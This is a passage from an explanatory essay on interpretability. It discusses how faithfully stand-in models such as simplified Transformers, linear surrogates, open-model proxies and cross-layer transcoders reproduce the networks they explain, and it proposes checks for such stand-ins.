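These are worst cases, but disagreements in compressed networks are in fact uneven, and most changed answers fall on inputs where the original network's margin is small. People often want explanations for these borderline decisions. The 3/n rule also assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones, so its bound doesn't apply when a stand-in is given a new kind of input.

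### Simplified Transformers on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested stand-ins for small Transformers on new kinds of input. A Transformer is the type of network behind most language models. Its attention heads determine which earlier parts of a text it uses at each position. A head does this by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with similar lists for the earlier positions, the keys. Researchers often simplify the keys and queries to see what a head picks out.

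The main task used strings of nested brackets of 20 types. The network had to predict which type of bracket closes next, at least ten positions after the matching bracket opened. It trained on 200,000 strings nested up to ten deep. On new strings, it was always right on familiar patterns of opening and closing, nearly always right on new ones, and right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

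Friedman and colleagues simplified the second of the network's two attention layers in three ways:

- Dimension reduction kept only the directions in which the keys and queries varied most over 1,000 training strings.
- Clustering replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
- One-hot attention made each position use only the earlier position with the highest score.

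After dimension reduction from 32 numbers to four, the simplified network gave the same answers as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns. On new patterns, its answers differed considerably from those of the original, which still got almost all of them right. A researcher who relied on the simplified version would have predicted failures that the original does not have. A version simplified by clustering also matched the original less well on new patterns and deeper nesting.

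One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original closely on new patterns but got slightly more answers right on deeper nesting, where it would have made the network look more reliable than it is.

The simplified versions lost some of the finer differences between bracket depths, which may explain the losses from dimension reduction. Matching brackets always have an even number of positions between them, and the keys and queries strongly encode whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. The simplified versions kept this coarse information, which may be enough for easy strings but not for harder ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might reduce the problem, but a detail that varies little could still be lost even if the network depends on it.

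They found a similar drop in a four-layer network trained only on Java functions to predict the next character of code. The researchers simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the predictions still matched on characters the original network got right, so every mismatch was a new error. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that seemed to help copy names from earlier in the function. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But agreement did not noticeably drop on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training.

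These networks were tiny, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Explanations of real language models usually involve many components, whose errors could add up or partly cancel. The experiments show that near-perfect agreement on familiar inputs doesn't rule out a wrong forecast for new ones, in either direction, but we can't use them to predict how large the drop will be elsewhere.

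### Linear stand-ins that miss a network's advantage

A stand-in can also reproduce most of a network's output but leave out the part that makes the network worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) showed this for networks that predict numbers rather than choose answers. The paper uses R², the share of a quantity's variation that a set of predictions accounts for.

A network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87, and an ordinary linear model trained on the same data reached 0.78. A linear stand-in trained on the network's outputs matched them closely, with an R² of 0.92, but it predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67, worse than the ordinary linear model.

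We would not expect a linear stand-in to beat the ordinary linear model, which is the best linear fit to the training data. The stand-in does worse because it also copies any of the network's errors that a linear model can reproduce, as a description of the network should.

The more serious problem is that the stand-in misses 8% of the variation in the network's predictions. The network's lead over the ordinary linear model is only 9% of the variation in costs, so the missing 8% could include most of what the network captures beyond a linear formula. Nobody can therefore use this stand-in to find out why the network predicts better than a linear model.

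Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linear stand-in's fidelity to the network, measured by R², was about 0.65 both in that range and among the highest incomes. Despite the similar fidelity, the stand-in's typical error was 0.20 higher than the network's in the middle range but 0.09 lower among the highest incomes, because the network did much worse there. Among the lowest incomes, fidelity dropped to 0.29, which a score from the middle range alone would not have revealed.

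### Matching answers and different reasons

One can compare models' reasons by removing parts of the input and seeing which removals matter to each model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) did this with eleven language models. It used open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, as stand-ins for closed ones that can only be queried over the internet. The stand-ins were not simpler than the models they replaced, and none of the models was trained to copy another for the study.

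The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, the researchers recorded a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to the probability of "false". Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds. It is 1 if one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's and 0 if they have no linear relation. The researchers then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured the change in log-odds. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' changes. If deleting a sentence changes one model's log-odds by 2 and barely changes the other's, the models rely on different evidence.

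The table gives medians over pairs of models.

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

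(The last four rows use sentence deletions.)

When all the questions are pooled, the models agree much more on the answer than on the evidence for it, but most of that gap disappears when questions with different correct answers are separated. Any two competent models lean towards "true" when that is correct and towards "false" when it isn't, and this alone produces a high correlation over the pooled questions. Raw agreement between accurate classifiers has the same problem.

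When both models are right, the order reverses. This reversal is hard to interpret because keeping only prompts where both models lean the same way narrows the range of log-odds, which usually lowers a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues themselves present it as a diagnostic alongside the overall figures.

The median attribution fidelity of 0.451 is still low, far below the 0.913 or higher at which five runs of the same models matched each other. It is also far above the squared correlation of 0.175 that remained after shuffling the movements among sentences with the same role, position and answers, a level two models can reach without responding to what a sentence says. The figure for single words is much lower, perhaps partly because one word usually matters little and tiny movements are hard to correlate.

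Similar internal activity was no better a guide to the models' reasons. The open models' average attention patterns matched with a median of 0.904, so the models mostly attended to the same parts of the prompt. But one model's attention was almost useless for predicting which deletions would affect another model's answer, with a median of 0.002. The size of the internal change after a deletion also matched well, at 0.843, but its direction relative to the two answers matched at only 0.201. How similar two models appear internally therefore depends on the measure used.

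### Replacement models for language models

Some stand-ins keep parts of the original network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic kept a language model's attention layers and replaced its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position of the text separately and are the hardest parts to interpret. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each has a meaning people can recognize, such as "the capital of Denmark".

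The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. With it in place, the model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had kept only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out easily predicted tokens, so the 50% figure does not apply to text in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports a match on about 50% of prompts from a standard text collection and does not mention the selection. Because the original was right on every selected prompt, the model with the transcoder was wrong whenever their predictions differed.

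Replacing even one layer can make a model's predictions much worse. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports that replacing a single MLP in a small language model raised its prediction loss to that of an earlier version trained on a quarter of the data.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the stand-in match the original exactly. They run the original, record how far each of the transcoder's outputs is from the true one, and add that difference back as an error term. If the transcoder gives 7 where the original gives 10, the error term is 3. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. A transcoder that always gave zero would match just as exactly, because the error terms would make up the entire difference. As the researchers acknowledge, an exact match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the stand-in reaches its output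 for the same reasons as the original.

Measuring how much of the answer passes through features rather than error terms is more informative. *Circuit Tracing* has two scores for this. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the words of the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit for important steps whose inputs are mostly features. On one example prompt, the largest cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while transcoders for individual layers scored 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for two small public models. A score of 0.8 on either measure does not mean that the models give the same answer 80% of the time.

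Neither score shows whether the original computes its answer in the same way as the stand-in. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by disturbing the activations in both models and comparing the changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences then accumulated across layers. They also removed features one at a time and recorded the effect on other features in the original. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the stand-in predicted.

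Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often, but their responses to disturbances were slightly less faithful in direction and much less faithful in size. So although agreement rose, the stand-ins reproduced the original's computation no better, and possibly worse.

### Explanations that change with the stand-in

If two stand-ins reproduce a network about equally well but yield different explanations, at most one of the explanations can be complete. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) repeatedly trained transcoders for one layer of a language model from different random starts. In the smallest transcoder, about 9,800 of roughly 32,000 features had a close match in another training run, and these accounted for 30% of all feature activity. In the largest, 22,000 of a million features had a match, and these accounted for 14%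 of the activity.

Most of the features that recurred, about 7,600 of the 9,800 in the smallest transcoder, corresponded to single neurons of the original layer. These features also responded to small input changes much as the original layer did. The other features mostly did not. They can still represent recognizable concepts, and transcoders detected specific two-word phrases far better than neurons did, but there is less reason to think the original network computes with them.

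Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a stand-in from the original's own neurons, keeping only the roughly 50 most active in each layer and training a simple linear correction to their output. Its predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original's than those of a model with transcoders, but it reproduced the layers' outputs much less accurately. A closer match in final predictions therefore doesn't guarantee a closer match inside the network.

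The choice of stand-in can decide whether an experiment seems to succeed. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated an experiment on how language models plan poetry, using several open models and cross-layer transcoders. The researchers intervened on transcoder features and measured how many times more likely the intended word became. The best result for each pairing of model and transcoder varied by a factor of more than a million, and the ranking of the pairings followed the transcoder rather than the model.

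Such ratios can mislead by themselves. In one case, the intervention made the word 157 times more likely, but its probability was still only about 4.5 in a million. In another, the word became 33,860 times more likely and reached 0.9%. The paper therefore recommends reporting the probability before and after the intervention, and whether the model's behavior changed.

### Using a stand-in whose disagreements are known

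A defender of stand-ins can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be complete. The researcher can run both models to find where the rules and the network disagree, then use the rules for the other 97% of applicants.

This defense is good when someone wants a summary of past decisions. The bank can list the applicants on whom the rules and the model disagree, and say that the rules account for the rest. But the known disagreements do not show where the stand-in will fail on new kinds of input. In Friedman and colleagues' experiments, a list of disagreements on familiar bracket patterns would have been almost empty, so it would have given little indication of where the stand-in would fail on unfamiliar ones.

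Two models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. The results from *Surrogate Fidelity* allow a rough test of how often agreement reflects shared reasons. For questions with the same correct answer, attribution fidelity was about 0.43. When the researchers kept only questions that both models got right, it rose to 0.56 for "true" and 0.51 for "false". Models that agree are therefore more likely to rely on the same evidence, but their attribution fidelity is still well below the 0.913 that repeated runs of one model reach.

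Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o, a closed one. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, the most influential sentence was the same for both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. An average over all prompts, about 59%, would hide this difference. The same pattern held for other pairs of models, so it seems possible to learn in advance where a stand-in is useful. Choosing the prompts on which the stand-in was most confident did not help.

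On the prompts where the open model scored 82%, random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and a simple rule based on overlapping words, with no language model, was right 63% of the time. The open model therefore improved on the simple rule by 19 percentage points.

The error terms in *Circuit Tracing* also show where the explanation is incomplete. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost everything at the scrambled words was an error term. The researchers could see from this that they were unable to trace why the model refused.

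Other gaps are not marked in this way. The model answered B to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, where option B was 1945. The resulting graph traced the answer to a feature that marks text following the letter B. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. So the defense works for gaps that a method can display, but there may be others that a researcher doesn't know about.

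### Checks for a stand-in

The loan researcher could test her rules in four ways before presenting them as an explanation. Published experiments support each test, though some details below are inferences from those experiments rather than established procedures.

The simplest baseline for a stand-in's agreement score is how often the network agrees with another model that is as accurate as the stand-in but never saw the network's outputs. If that model agrees with the network just as often, the score is no evidence that the stand-in has captured anything specific to that network. Extending Stanton and colleagues' independent-teacher control to interpretable stand-ins in this way is an inference.

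Interpretable stand-ins are often less accurate than the network. When they are, the researcher can train the same kind of simple model on the correct labels as a control. If rules trained this way agree with the network on 96% of applicants, the 97% agreement for the copied rules shows little about what they gained from copying it. Eshbaugh trained such a control, the ordinary linear model, but compared it only with the data and not with the network.

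**Agreement is best measured on the inputs that need explaining.** Friedman and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on data unlike the training data, and Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a stand-in on the behavior being explained. By the 3/n rule, a researcher who wants to claim less than 5% disagreement on recent immigrants needs about 60 randomly chosen applications from that group, with no disagreement on any of them.

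For a single decision, it also makes sense to look at the network's margin, though this is an inference from the work on compression and repeated runs. If the network's top two answers are nearly tied, a match could easily be luck, and a mismatch may not reflect a flaw in the stand-in, since the network's answer might change when it runs on different software.

Researchers can test an interpretable stand-in by making the same change to it and to the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this by disturbing internal activations, and Chlenski and colleagues did it by deleting text. The most useful change is one for which rival explanations predict different results, such as raising an applicant's income while leaving the postcode alone. That advice is an inference from the logic of the test.

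With attention fixed, the way the stand-in is built nearly guarantees the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another, so an intervention that tests this effect can hardly fail. Ameisen and colleagues therefore count only the later effects as a real test. For example, if feature A excites B and B excites C, then suppressing A should also weaken C.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared features across training runs, and the same comparison could also be required for explanations, by training the stand-in more than once. If one run produces rules about income and the next produces rules about postcodes, each with 97% agreement, the agreement score doesn't show which of them the network uses. To find out, a researcher would have to change the incomes and the postcodes separately and see how the network responds.
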